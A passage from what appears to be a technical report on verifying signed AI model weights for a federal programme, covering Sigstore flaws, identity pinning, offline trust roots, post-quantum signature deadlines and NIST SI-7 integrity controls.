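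Two flaws found in 2026 undermined that comparison of times. Version 2.0.0 of sigstore-java left it out by mistake. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-48791*, someone who had stolen a temporary key could therefore reuse it with an old certificate. Version 2.1.0 restored the check. Sigstore's developers had also built their shared test for this check incorrectly. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48816* describes the other flaw, which was in sigstore-js. For some bundles in an older format, the software read the time from a field that the log's proof did not cover, so an attacker who supplied the bundle could choose the time.

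### Who has to be honest

Sigstore's users no longer have to protect a key for years, but they have to trust more parties. The *security model* for PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, compares Fulcio to the certificate authorities that link a secure website's domain name to a public key. If Fulcio issued a certificate without a genuine login, the recipient could sign under somebody else's name.

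The public logs make such abuse visible. A developer can watch the certificate log for its name and investigate any certificate it did not request. It can check for unexpected signatures in Rekor the same way. Sigstore's *Security model* explains that nobody can change or remove an entry without detection, provided that somebody monitors the log. Rekor's operator could forge times more easily over a short period, so the log also signs its state at intervals to leave evidence. The logs give little protection if nobody watches them, so a programme should ask its developer who checks for unexpected entries.

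The software must also check that a log entry belongs to the signature being verified. Cosign, Sigstore's general-purpose signing tool, did not always do so. According to Debian's *CVE-2026-22703*, an attacker who had stolen an identity or key could attach an unrelated Rekor entry and still pass verification. The developer would then have found no record of the malicious signature in the log. Versions 2.6.2 and 3.0.4 fixed this. Requiring entries in several logs is a further safeguard, but Debian's *CVE-2026-49834* reports that sigstore-go, before version 1.2.0, could count several entries from one log as entries from different logs, so a single compromised log could satisfy the requirement.

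Logs can't prevent the theft of a login. Fulcio can't distinguish a thief with a valid token from the account's owner, and a compromised identity provider could issue tokens for any of its users. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes requiring a minimum number of identity providers to confirm the same identity, so that breaking into one of them is not enough. This would make theft harder, but signers would have to maintain more accounts and recipients would have to perform a more complicated check.

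Recovering from a stolen identity is also awkward, because Rekor keeps illegitimate entries along with the rest and most victims want to keep using their name. A session at KubeCon + CloudNativeCon Europe (2025), a cloud software conference, addressed this problem. Changing the password stops new signatures, but the thief's existing signatures still verify. The developer can ask recipients to reject particular digests, or everything signed under that identity between two dates. Recipients of a model signed with a bare key could not apply the second rule, because they have no reliable signing dates.

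### Naming the expected signer

Anyone with a Google or GitHub account can get a certificate from Fulcio. If the programme accepts every valid Sigstore signature, an attacker can replace the weights of the maintenance model, sign the new files with a free account and pass verification. The signature would still reveal later changes and the log would contain the attacker's account name, but the programme would have no evidence that the files came from the developer.

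For this reason, the OMS verification command takes the expected identity and identity provider from the recipient. In Red Hat's example, these are an email address and GitHub's login service. The programme has to get both from a source other than the bundle.

The provider matters because the same email address can belong to a Google account and a GitHub account with different passwords. Suppose the developer signs through Google and has forgotten about an old GitHub account. An attacker who takes over the GitHub account could get a certificate with the developer's email address, and a verifier would catch it only by checking the provider.

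For automated builds, the identity is normally a particular workflow in a code repository. Cosign also lets recipients accept any identity that matches a pattern. A pattern covering the developer's whole GitHub organisation is convenient, but recipients would then accept a signature from an experimental repository that far more people can edit. The programme should name the release workflow exactly and update the name when the developer moves it.

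Even an exact name does not protect against a compromised workflow. Nesbitt's survey *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (2026) notes that when a workflow's identity is the publishing credential, anyone who takes over the workflow can publish a malicious release, as attackers did with the Ultralytics AI library in 2024. Nesbitt also distinguishes a publisher's signature from a registry's. A registry that signs everything it receives shows that the download matches the upload, which protects against a tampered mirror, but a file uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine release. When a model hub offers signed models, the programme should find out whether the developer or the hub signed them.

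### What a valid signature supports

If verification succeeds with the expected identity and provider, the programme can conclude that somebody who controlled that key or identity signed these bytes at about the recorded time, and that the bytes have not changed since.

The person in control could be a thief, an insider acting without permission or an intruder who has taken over a build workflow. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer trained the model or even ran it. An engineer can download another company's weights and add a valid signature of their own.

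"These bytes" are the files in the manifest. The claim does not cover files the signer excluded or anything the model downloads when it runs.

The signing time comes from Rekor or a timestamp authority, so it is as reliable as those services. It is the time when somebody signed the files, which may be months after training ended. An OMS signature made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate has no independent record of the time, so it supports a claim only about the signer and the bytes.

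The assurance that the weights have not changed since signing depends on the hash function and the signature algorithm, and it applies only at the moment of checking. Someone could alter the weights on the server a minute later.

### The flaw published on 3 December 2026

On 3 December 2026, Sigstore's maintainers published a security advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, about a flaw that removed the ten-minute limit. The security company Chainguard had found the flaw using a system of AI models that probe running software and human engineers who review the results. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker with one stolen login token could have forged valid signatures indefinitely.

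Sigstore's design relies on nobody being able to make new signatures under a certificate after its ten-minute lifetime ends and the signer deletes the temporary private key. This holds only if signing requires a secret. Ed25519, one of the signature algorithms Sigstore accepts, uses points on a mathematical curve as public keys. One of these, the identity point, behaves much like zero in addition. If it is used as the public key, a single fixed 64-byte signature is valid for every message, so anyone can sign without a secret and deleting the private key achieves nothing. Sigstore's software should have rejected the identity point as a public key but accepted it.

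The timestamps should have limited the damage, but they relied on the assumption that a signature fits only one message. A timestamp of this kind shows that a particular signature existed at a particular time, which normally dates the file too. When one signature fits every message, the timestamp no longer dates the file, and a certificate that expired long ago can appear to cover a model made yesterday. Chainguard says that neither the unusual key nor the timestamp design was broken on its own, which is why tools that test one code repository at a time missed the problem.

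For the maintenance model, this could have allowed someone to substitute weights with an apparently valid signature from the developer, long after the developer had recovered the stolen account. Checking for the expected identity would not have exposed the substitution, because the certificate would have contained that identity. A server that also checked a pinned digest would have refused the files.

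Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and the maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python libraries the same day. Earlier releases lack the fix, including sigstore-go 1.2.1, which had fixed the problem with expired keys in the summer. Teams can find the exact version numbers in the advisory.

Recipients have to install the update themselves, and on an isolated network somebody has to carry it in. Even if Fulcio refuses such keys from now on, out-of-date verification software could still accept a certificate issued before the fix. The OMS tool uses the separate sigstore-python library for Sigstore signatures, so an engineer should check the installed versions of both.

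### Verifying without a connection

A classified network has no connection to Fulcio, Rekor or a public login service. The programme can still verify a Sigstore signature there, because the bundle already contains the certificate, the log entry and proof that the entry is in the log. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists offline verification among the features behind Sigstore's wider adoption, which includes model signing in NVIDIA's NGC catalogue since July 2025.

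The recipient's software also needs a trust root, a small set of files containing the certificates and public keys of Fulcio, the logs and any timestamp authorities. The trust root should reach the isolated network separately from the model. An attacker who could replace both on one removable drive could set up a false Fulcio, use it to sign altered weights and supply a trust root that makes the signature verify.

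An offline check can't take account of later reports, such as a developer reporting a stolen account or someone monitoring the log finding a certificate that Fulcio should not have issued. Staff with internet access should therefore look for such reports before each transfer and warn the offline site if one appears afterwards.

The trust root also changes. Sigstore replaces keys from time to time, and it would have to withdraw one that somebody had stolen. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* explains that it distributes the trust root through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering updates safely even if an attacker takes over the server. As Nesbitt describes it, TUF divides the work among four kinds of key:

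| TUF key | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | Which keys are valid for the other roles |
| Targets | Which files exist, and their digests |
| Snapshot | Which version of this information is current |
| Timestamp | A short-lived statement that the snapshot is still current |

Only the timestamp key has to be online, and an attacker who steals it can't add or alter a file. Version numbers that only go up prevent a rollback attack, in which the attacker supplies an older version. Expiry dates expose a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps supplying the same old information. Changing the trusted keys requires several of the root keys, which their holders keep offline.

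An isolated network receives no new TUF data automatically, much like the victim of a freeze attack. Its administrators can bring in fresh data on a schedule, or install a fixed trust root and turn off automatic updates. If they use a fixed trust root, they must keep track of when it is out of date. An outdated trust root may reject a genuine new model because its signer's certificate comes from a newer Fulcio key, but somebody will notice that failure. If the trust root still contains a key that Sigstore has withdrawn, bad signatures will pass without any error. Updating the trust root with every model transfer, and immediately when Sigstore withdraws a key, would limit how long this can happen.

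### Signing inside an isolated network

The programme itself has to sign the fine-tuned maintenance model. If it does this on an isolated network, it can use its own certificate authority with keys stored in hardware, or run a private copy of Sigstore.

A private Sigstore needs its own Fulcio, a login provider, a log or timestamp authority, and a way to distribute the trust root. Its operators also face flaws that do not affect users of the public service. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24122* says that Cosign before version 3.0.5 could accept signatures even though an issuing certificate had expired. This may affect private deployments with custom certificate setups, but not the public one. GCVE records a flaw in an old TUF client that allowed a malicious repository to direct files outside their intended folder. The public service was safe because a group of trusted people has to approve its TUF data,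 but a private repository run by one administrator may have no such group.

Anyone running Fulcio also has to patch it. Debian's *CVE-2026-49478* reports that in versions up to 1.8.5, a malicious or compromised login provider could substitute the keys Fulcio uses to check tokens. Version 1.8.6 fixed the problem.

A private log is weaker evidence than the public one because outsiders can't monitor it and the same administrators may run both the log and the certificate authority. A separate team, such as the programme's auditors, would need to monitor the log and keep copies of its signed state.

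For a programme with a few signers and an occasional new model, a certificate authority with hardware keys seems the better choice, especially since the Defense Department already runs one. The programme should add a timestamp service or keep a dated record of each root digest, because OMS certificate signatures don't include the signing time. A private Sigstore makes more sense for an organisation with many automated pipelines, each of which would otherwise need a long-lived key.

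### What the public log reveals

On a connected machine, the OMS signing command uses public Sigstore unless the engineer chooses another method. After the engineer logs in, the software creates a permanent public record in the Rekor log. The record contains digests, the signature and the certificate, but not the weights or the list of file names.

The certificate can reveal details about an unreleased model. It contains the signer's email address or the names of the repository and workflow, and the repository may well be named after the project. Anyone reading the log could learn that a particular contractor signed something on a given date, and a series of entries would show how often the project produces new versions. Someone who later obtained the signature file could match it to its entry to learn when the developer signed the model, and nobody can delete the entry after a mistake.

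A developer with an unreleased or classified model should therefore sign with a private method and block access to the public Sigstore service from the machines that hold the files. Because an OMS signature is separate from the model, the developer can add a public Sigstore signature on release day without changing the weights.

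## Which algorithms federal systems may use

Every OMS signature uses a hash function to compute the digests and a signature algorithm to sign the statement that lists them. Federal rules limit the choice of both. The rules for hash functions have been stable for years, but those for signatures tightened in the second half of 2026.

### Second preimages and collisions

To replace a weight file whose digest the developer has published, an outsider has to find a different file with the same digest, which cryptographers call a second preimage. With an ideal 256-bit hash function, each attempt has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of success, so the search takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

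A dishonest supplier has an easier task, because it can prepare two files before anyone records a digest. It needs only a collision, which is any two files with the same digest. N candidate files form about N²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of matching, so a match becomes likely once N reaches about 2¹²⁸. The supplier could submit the harmless file for testing, let the programme record its digest, and later deliver the harmful one, which would pass every digest check.

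Even the easier attack is infeasible, because 2¹²⁸ attempts would take about 11 billion years at 10²¹ hashes a second, roughly the rate of the whole Bitcoin network in 2025.

SHA-256 is slightly weaker against second-preimage attacks on long files than an ideal hash would be. It processes a file in 64-byte blocks, and an outside attacker can try to match the intermediate result after any block instead of only the final digest. A single 140 GB file has about 2³¹ blocks, which reduces the work of finding a second preimage from 2²⁵⁶ hash computations to about 2²²⁵, still far more than the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed to find a collision.

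MD5 and SHA-1, two older hash functions, fail because researchers found faster ways to produce collisions. Finding a collision in MD5's 128-bit digest should take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, but a laptop can now do it in seconds. In 2020, researchers showed that they could extend two different beginnings of their choice into files with the same SHA-1 digest, for tens of thousands of dollars in computing. A weight file has ample room for the few hundred random-looking bytes this method needs.

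Nobody has a practical second-preimage attack on either function. An old MD5 checksum from an honest developer therefore still protects against an outsider replacing the file, but not against a supplier who prepared two versions with the same checksum.

### What SC-13 and FIPS validation require

SC-13, the control on cryptographic protection, requires an organisation to decide what it uses cryptography for and which types each use needs. All three baselines include it. The control doesn't specify the types, but other rules largely do. Civilian agencies must use algorithms that NIST has approved, mostly in its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). National security systems, which include classified networks and many military ones, follow a shorter list from the National Security Agency (NSA).

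NIST approves the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, and the newer SHA-3 family. It already bars SHA-1 from most new signatures, and its draft *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposes a schedule for retiring SHA-1 and the 224-bit hash functions altogether. Federal systems may therefore use SHA-256, the OMS default, but not BLAKE3.

Federal systems must run approved algorithms in a cryptographic module that has a validation certificate. The module is the software library or device that does the calculation. An accredited laboratory tests it against the FIPS 140-3 standard, and NIST then validates it. NIST treats cryptography from an unvalidated module as providing no protection. NIST scheduled the remaining certificates under the previous edition, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, so a programme buying a new module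 should ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

An ordinary installation of the OMS tool probably fails this test. The tool signs with the Python package cryptography, whose prebuilt downloads include their own copy of OpenSSL and do not use OpenSSL's validated module. Engineers can build the package against a validated copy or sign with a validated hardware device through PKCS#11. They also need a validated module for hashing and verifying signatures, a requirement that is easy to overlook when the signing key is in certified hardware.

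### Signature algorithms and their sizes

The NSA's current list is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0). Its predecessor, CNSA 1.0, remains acceptable for some systems during the transition. The table compares the NSA's choices with NIST's.

| Algorithm | Signature size | Approved by NIST | In CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA with the P-256 curve | 64 bytes | Yes | No |
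| ECDSA with the P-384 curve | 96 bytes | Yes | No, but in CNSA 1.0 |
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | Yes | No |
| RSA-3072 | 384 bytes | Yes | No, but in CNSA 1.0 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | Yes | No |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | Yes | Yes |
| SLH-DSA | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes | Yes | No |
| LMS and XMSS | Typically 1,800 to 2,800 bytes | Yes | For software and firmware only |

ECDSA and Ed25519 use elliptic curves, and RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. A large enough quantum computer could break all three. Nobody has built one, but NIST has standardised replacements, known as post-quantum algorithms, that should resist quantum attacks.

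ML-DSA is the general-purpose replacement. Its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, so systems that reserve a fixed space for signatures need at least that much. Regenscheid (2026) lists 4,595 bytes in slides for NIST, which was the size before NIST's final changes to the algorithm.

SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions, so an attack that broke lattice-based schemes would not break it. It signs slowly, but this hardly matters for a model that a developer signs once. In April 2026 NIST released a draft with additional versions for keys that make a limited number of signatures, according to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. These versions are well suited to model developers, since few publish more than a handful of releases a year.

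LMS and XMSS also rely on hash functions, but they are stateful, meaning the signer has a fixed supply of one-time keys and must record which ones it has used. Signing twice with the same one-time key can let an attacker forge signatures. An engineer could accidentally reuse a key by restoring the signing machine from a backup with an old record, so NIST requires hardware that never exports the keys. CNSA 2.0 allows LMS and XMSS for software and firmware, but a programme should ask the NSA whether model weights count as software before using either scheme to sign them.

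Signature size is no reason to avoid any of these algorithms. A developer signs the manifest once, however large the model is, and even the largest SLH-DSA signature is less than one two-millionth the size of a 140 GB model.

Sigstore usually uses ECDSA with P-256 for its temporary keys. This is acceptable for civilian agencies today but has never been on either CNSA list. The hash function is also a problem for national security systems, because CNSA 2.0 calls for SHA-384 or SHA-512 and OMS 1.1.1 offers neither. A maintenance model on a classified network would therefore need either an exception or a separate list of SHA-384 digests signed with ML-DSA-87.

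### The federal deadlines

On 22 June 2026 the President signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). Through the Office of Management and Budget, it requires agencies to move high-impact systems and designated high-value assets to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. The deadline for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key for encryption, is 31 December 2030. The order excludes national security systems and sets no deadline for moderate-impact systems that are not designated as high-value assets. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes it as bringing the whole federal deadline forward to 2030, which is broader than the order's text.

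The order gives federal procurement officials 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by 31 December 2030. If the final rule keeps that date, a contractor that signs the fine-tuned maintenance model could need a post-quantum signature a year before the agencies do. NIST has the same 180 days to speed up its validation of cryptographic modules.

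NIST's own timetable covers many more systems. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing quantum-vulnerable algorithms. NIST published this final version of IR 8547 on 27 October. NIST will deprecate the algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). NIST mathematician Dustin Moody describes a deprecated algorithm as "allowed but at the user's own risk" (Coker, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, 2026).

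The final version of NIST IR 8547 is stricter than the draft. In the draft table, as reproduced by the energy-industry standards body NAESB, stronger keys, such as those on P-256, stay acceptable, without deprecation, until 2035. Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, reports that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 at every approved key size. Moving from P-256 to P-384 therefore doesn't give a programme more time before deprecation.

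Federal systems can keep using SHA-256. According to Regenscheid, NIST will continue to approve symmetric algorithms, including hash functions, that provide at least 128 bits of security against ordinary computers.

National security systems reach their first deadline much sooner, on 1 January 2027. Otto writes that new acquisitions must use quantum-resistant algorithms from that day, but NSA (2026) announced in October that new commercial systems must be "capable of supporting" them. A product that can switch to ML-DSA but still signs with ECDSA might meet the NSA's requirement but not the one Otto describes, so the contract should specify which algorithm the supplier will use. The NSA also plans to phase out, by 2030, older systems that cannot support the new algorithms.

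Agencies are not well prepared. A Government Accountability Office report of 6 October found that none of 24 major agencies had fully addressed three preparatory practices, according to EconoTimes. The gaps included incomplete system inventories.

### The announcements of December 2026

On 2 December, the NSA (2026) advised owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up the transition immediately. AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agency did not name any algorithm. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

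Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms in the first half of 2027.

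More specific claims are inferences. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The argument rests on a list in the advisory, where the NSA tells operators to look for EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. The NSA does not list RSA, and it accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 for root certificates when organisations update their infrastructure. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since none of the agencies mentioned a breakthrough in quantum hardware.

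Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure that the NSA's list is evidence of a new attack, because the NSA had already recommended P-384 and RSA (3,072 bits or more) and would probably have printed a similar list anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, also notes that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, and that leaving out Ed25519 does not imply it is insecure.

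Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, suspects a wider problem. In a post reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), he confirmed that he had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

Hurst's objection weakens the argument from the list, but the statement of 5 December makes the warning hard to dismiss as routine. The two companies recommend the post-quantum standards because those standards rest on different mathematics, which suggests a weakness in RSA, elliptic curves or both. A programme that cannot yet use ML-DSA has good reason to replace P-256 and Ed25519 with P-384 or RSA-3072, but should treat either as temporary because the weakness may not be limited to 256-bit curves.

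The recent flaw in Sigstore's handling of Ed25519 keys was a programming error, not a weakness in the algorithm's mathematics.

ML-DSA was also in the news that week. Anthropic had published research on lattice problems, which Matishak and Martin describe as theoretical and without practical consequences for today's systems. Anthropic said, however, that its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen. The statement of 5 December says the NSA's advisory is unrelated to this work, although Otto presented it as a response. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security" of its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to speed up their transition.

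ML-DSA is therefore still the right default. A developer who worries about the security of lattice-based cryptography could add an SLH-DSA signature with little overhead, although that signature would not count towards CNSA 2.0 compliance.

### What happens to models already signed

Anyone who can break P-256 can work out a private key from its public key. An attacker could then alter the maintenance model's weights, build a correct manifest for the altered files and sign it with the developer's key. The forged signature would be indistinguishable from one the developer made.

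Deleting temporary keys, as Sigstore does, would not help, because each public key remains in a certificate in a public log, and the attacker could use it to recover the private key. The same breakthrough might also let the attacker forge the recorded signing time, which should otherwise expose the forgery. Sigstore's original Rekor log signs its entries with P-256, and the log it introduced in 2025 uses Ed25519. Searching the public log would show that the forged entry is missing, but an offline verifier can't do that.

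A digest doesn't depend on any private key. If the programme recorded the model's SHA-256 root digest and its hashing settings in the authorisation record, an attacker would need a second preimage to replace the files undetected, even if ECDSA were broken. The programme must protect that record with something other than ECDSA, such as restricted access or a printed copy, and must create it while the old signature is still trustworthy.

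None of the December announcements suggests a weakness in SHA-256. One version of SLH-DSA uses SHA-256, so a practical second-preimage attack on the hash would probably have affected the post-quantum standards too. Programmes should verify existing models and record their digests now, even if they can't replace the signatures for years.

Re-signing is the lasting remedy. The signer hashes the files again, confirms that the root digest matches the one on record, and signs the manifest with a post-quantum algorithm. Without that comparison, the signer could put a genuine new signature on a forged model. If the developer no longer exists or won't re-sign, the programme can sign instead, but its signature would show only that the programme vouched for those files. To show where the files came from, the programme would have to keep the developer's original signature and a record of when it was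 verified.

Recipients then have to stop accepting the old key. Hurst points out that if an attacker can forge certificates under an old root certificate, every client that still trusts that root is exposed, even if the client also trusts the new one. Similarly, a server that accepts both keys for the maintenance model is no safer than the weaker key.

A developer may publish two signatures, one with ECDSA for older software and one with the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA. An attacker must break both algorithms to fool a recipient that requires both signatures. If the recipient accepts either one, an attacker who can forge ECDSA signatures can simply delete the ML-DSA signature. Older software that can't check ML-DSA must accept ECDSA alone, so each recipient should start requiring the ML-DSA signature as soon as its software can check it.

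A trusted timestamp can preserve the value of an old signature. If it shows that the developer signed in 2025, and nobody could break P-256 until 2026, the signature is still good evidence. This works only if attackers can't forge the timestamp, so the programme should obtain a new timestamp, made with a post-quantum algorithm, over the old signature and any earlier timestamp. It should do this soon. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they made their discoveries, and others may have made them earlier, so nobody outside can be sure of the last safe date. OMS signatures made with bare keys carry no signing time, so a digest recorded early is their only protection.

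### Post-quantum support in Sigstore and OMS

The signing tools are behind the post-quantum deadlines. In 2025 Sigstore's developers added names for ML-DSA-65 and ML-DSA-87 to its shared file format, but warned that they were experimental and not yet fully functional. Sigstore's public service continued to issue certificates for RSA and elliptic-curve keys. OMS 1.1.1 signs with elliptic-curve keys on P-256, P-384 or P-521 and has no post-quantum option, though a developer using its bare-key or certificate method can at least choose P-384.

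Until that changes, a programme can add the missing protection with OpenSSL, which has supported ML-DSA and SLH-DSA since version 3.5, released in April 2025. The signer first makes an OMS signature, then signs the model.sig file with ML-DSA. Since model.sig contains the digest of every file in the manifest, the ML-DSA signature covers the whole model. The recipient checks the ML-DSA signature first and then runs the normal OMS verification, which compares the model with the manifest. The ML-DSA signature file should be kept outside the model's directory, because OMS would otherwise treat it as an unexpected addition and reject the model.

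## Checking integrity under SI-7

A signature protects the maintenance model only if somebody checks it and acts when the check fails. Part a of SI-7 covers detecting unauthorised changes, and part b covers the actions that follow.

NIST leaves each organisation to fill in which items SI-7 covers and what actions to take when an unauthorised change is detected. Its discussion of the control lists operating systems, middleware and applications as examples of software, and personal data and security metadata as examples of information. Weights are not among the examples, so the system owner has to name them. Under NIST's SP 800-53B, the values an organisation fills in become a permanent part of the control and are recorded in its security plan.

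The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles property and purchasing for the federal government, published its own entries for SI-7 in its *IT Security Procedural Guide* (2025). The guide lists the items to protect as "GSA software, firmware, and information", which would cover any weights the agency holds but doesn't specify which directory to hash. The only action under part b is to notify the system owner, the security officers and the incident response team, so a server could meet this entry and still load altered weights. *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, from FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use, puts SI-7 in its Class C and Class D baselines but assigns no values for the blanks.

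The programme could fill in the control for the maintenance model like this:

| Part of the control | Example entry |
|---|---|
| SI-7a, items | Every file in the production model directory (weights, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code), the software that loads the model, the frozen training snapshot, and the record of reference digests |
| SI-7a, method | Compare the model's OMS root digest with the value in the baseline configuration, using the recorded hashing settings, and reject files that are not in the manifest |
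| SI-7b, actions | Refuse to load the altered files, keep a copy for investigation, load a verified copy, and notify the system owner and incident response team within 15 minutes |
| SI-7(1), timing | On receipt, after each deployment, each time a server loads the model, after any security incident, and at least once a day |
| SI-7(7), incidents | Treat any unexplained mismatch in a model file or a reference digest as a security incident |

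SI-7 has no parameter for specifying the integrity-checking method, but SP 800-53B allows an organisation to add such detail, provided the addition does not alter the control's wording or intent.

### Enhancements and their baselines

The table shows which SP 800-53B baselines include SI-7, its enhancements most relevant to a model, and CM-14, a separate control on signed components. The low baseline includes none of them.

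| Control | Requirement | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-7 | Detect unauthorised changes and act on them | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(1) | Check at startup, at chosen events or at a chosen frequency | Yes | Yes |
| SI-7(2) | Notify named staff automatically | No | Yes |
| SI-7(5) | Respond automatically | No | Yes |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | No | No |
| SI-7(7) | Include detected changes in incident response | Yes | Yes |
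| SI-7(15) | Authenticate software and firmware cryptographically before installation | No | Yes |
| CM-14 | Block installation of software and firmware without an approved signature | No | No |

These selections are still current, because NIST's August 2025 revision of the catalogue, which aimed to improve the security of software updates and patches, left the baselines unchanged (NIST, 2025). GSA's guide is inconsistent about which baselines include SI-7. Its summary table applies the control to moderate systems, in agreement with SP 800-53B, but the table under the control itself marks only the high column.

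A defence programme should also look up each entry in CNSSI 1253, *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (CNSS, 2022), because its selections can differ.

SI-7(1) lets the owner choose one or more of three kinds of timing. An owner who chooses only startup could run a server for six months without a check. GSA requires all three, with a check at least monthly. If someone altered a file at a random moment between monthly checks, the change would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average. Hashing the model takes about 20 seconds on fast storage, so a daily check adds little work.

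The moderate baseline does not require the automatic notification in SI-7(2), but the programme should add it whatever its baseline, because staff can't act on a mismatch recorded in a log that nobody has read.

For SI-7(7), GSA's entry covers the two examples in NIST's discussion, which are unauthorised changes to configuration settings and unauthorised increases in user privileges. It does not cover altered weights unless the agency treats them as configuration settings. A programme that copies these examples could therefore detect a substituted model without alerting its incident response team.

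### Whether a moderate system must use cryptography

NIST's discussion of SI-7 lists parity checks, cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) and cryptographic hashes as integrity-checking mechanisms. No baseline includes SI-7(6), the enhancement that requires cryptography. Read literally, SI-7 therefore allows a moderate-impact system to check the integrity of its weights with only a CRC.

A parity bit records whether the number of 1s in a block of data is odd or even, so flipping any two bits leaves it unchanged. CRC-32 is much better at catching accidental changes. It treats the file as one long binary polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps a 32-bit remainder. Random corruption has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the remainder unchanged.

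Neither method stops an attacker. After altering a weight file, the attacker can calculate in a fraction of a second four bytes that restore the original CRC-32. Those four bytes hold only two of the model's 70 billion weights. No comparable shortcut exists for SHA-256.

An assessor could still reasonably reject a CRC, because NIST's discussion attributes unauthorised changes to "errors or malicious activity" and a CRC reliably detects only errors. But an owner could reply that NIST itself names CRCs as a method and left SI-7(6) out of the baseline.

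The moderate baseline requires cryptography elsewhere, for information in transit under SC-8(1), stored information under SC-28(1) and backups under CP-9(8). Organisations often meet SC-28(1) by encrypting the disk. This protects the data on a stolen drive, but an intruder logged in to the running server can still rewrite a weight file, and the system will encrypt the new version like any other file.

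The maintenance programme should therefore add SI-7(6). NIST's discussion of that enhancement describes digital signatures and signed hashes, and OMS fits that description. An unsigned digest stored beside the model would add little protection.

### Software or information

SI-7 covers software, firmware and information, so the owner only has to name the model weights as covered, without deciding which of the three they are. That decision matters for SI-7(15) and CM-14, which apply only to software and firmware.

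Weights can reasonably be called software. The catalogue's glossary includes data associated with a program in its definition of software, and changing a model's weights changes what the program does. However, weights do nothing until another program reads them, and Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act lists source code and numerical parameters separately. The file format can settle the question. A weight file in Python's pickle format is software on any reading, because it can contain instructions that run when someone loads it. The safetensors format holds only numbers and a description of them.

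Guidance written for program code does not always fit weights. NIST's *Software Security in Supply Chains* asks agencies to extend the tools they use under SI-7 to cover NIST's minimum software verification techniques. These include fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input to see whether it fails. Fuzzing can find flaws in the software that loads a weight file, but it can't show whether the file contains the right weights.

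The programme can avoid arguments over whether weights count as software by naming the weight files under SI-7(15) and CM-14 and recording that it treats them as software for those controls. Otherwise the software and data teams may each assume that the other checks the weights.

If weights are treated as software, they also fall under CM-7(5), which is in the moderate and high baselines. It requires organizations to list the programs allowed to run and block all others. NIST suggests verifying the listed programs with signatures, checksums or hashes, before they run or at system startup.

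CM-14 is stricter than SI-7(15) in that it requires a signature made with a certificate that the organisation recognises and approves. An OMS signature made with a bare key would not meet that wording. A Sigstore signature could meet it, if the organisation approves Sigstore's certificate authority and the expected signer. The programme also has to decide what "installation" means for a model. Copying the files into the production store is a sensible choice, because every server takes its copy from there.

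### When to check

A successful check covers one copy of the files at one moment. The programme needs checks at several points:

1. On receipt. The engineer verifies the developer's signature on the machine that downloads the model, and again after the files reach the programme's own network. The engineer then records the root digest as the reference for later checks.
2. In storage. A scheduled job hashes the files again and compares the result with the reference. The reference has to be somewhere that an intruder on the storage server can't write to. Some monitoring tools save time by looking only at each file's size and modification date. An attacker can defeat them by overwriting weights with the same number of bytes and resetting the date.
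3. At deployment. Ten servers hold ten copies of the model, and checking the master copy reveals nothing about errors or tampering in the others. Each server should check its own copy after the transfer.
4. At loading. This check catches anything that changed after deployment, including while the server was switched off.
5. While running. The model now works from memory. Checks on the stored files protect the next load, but give no information about the weights already in use.

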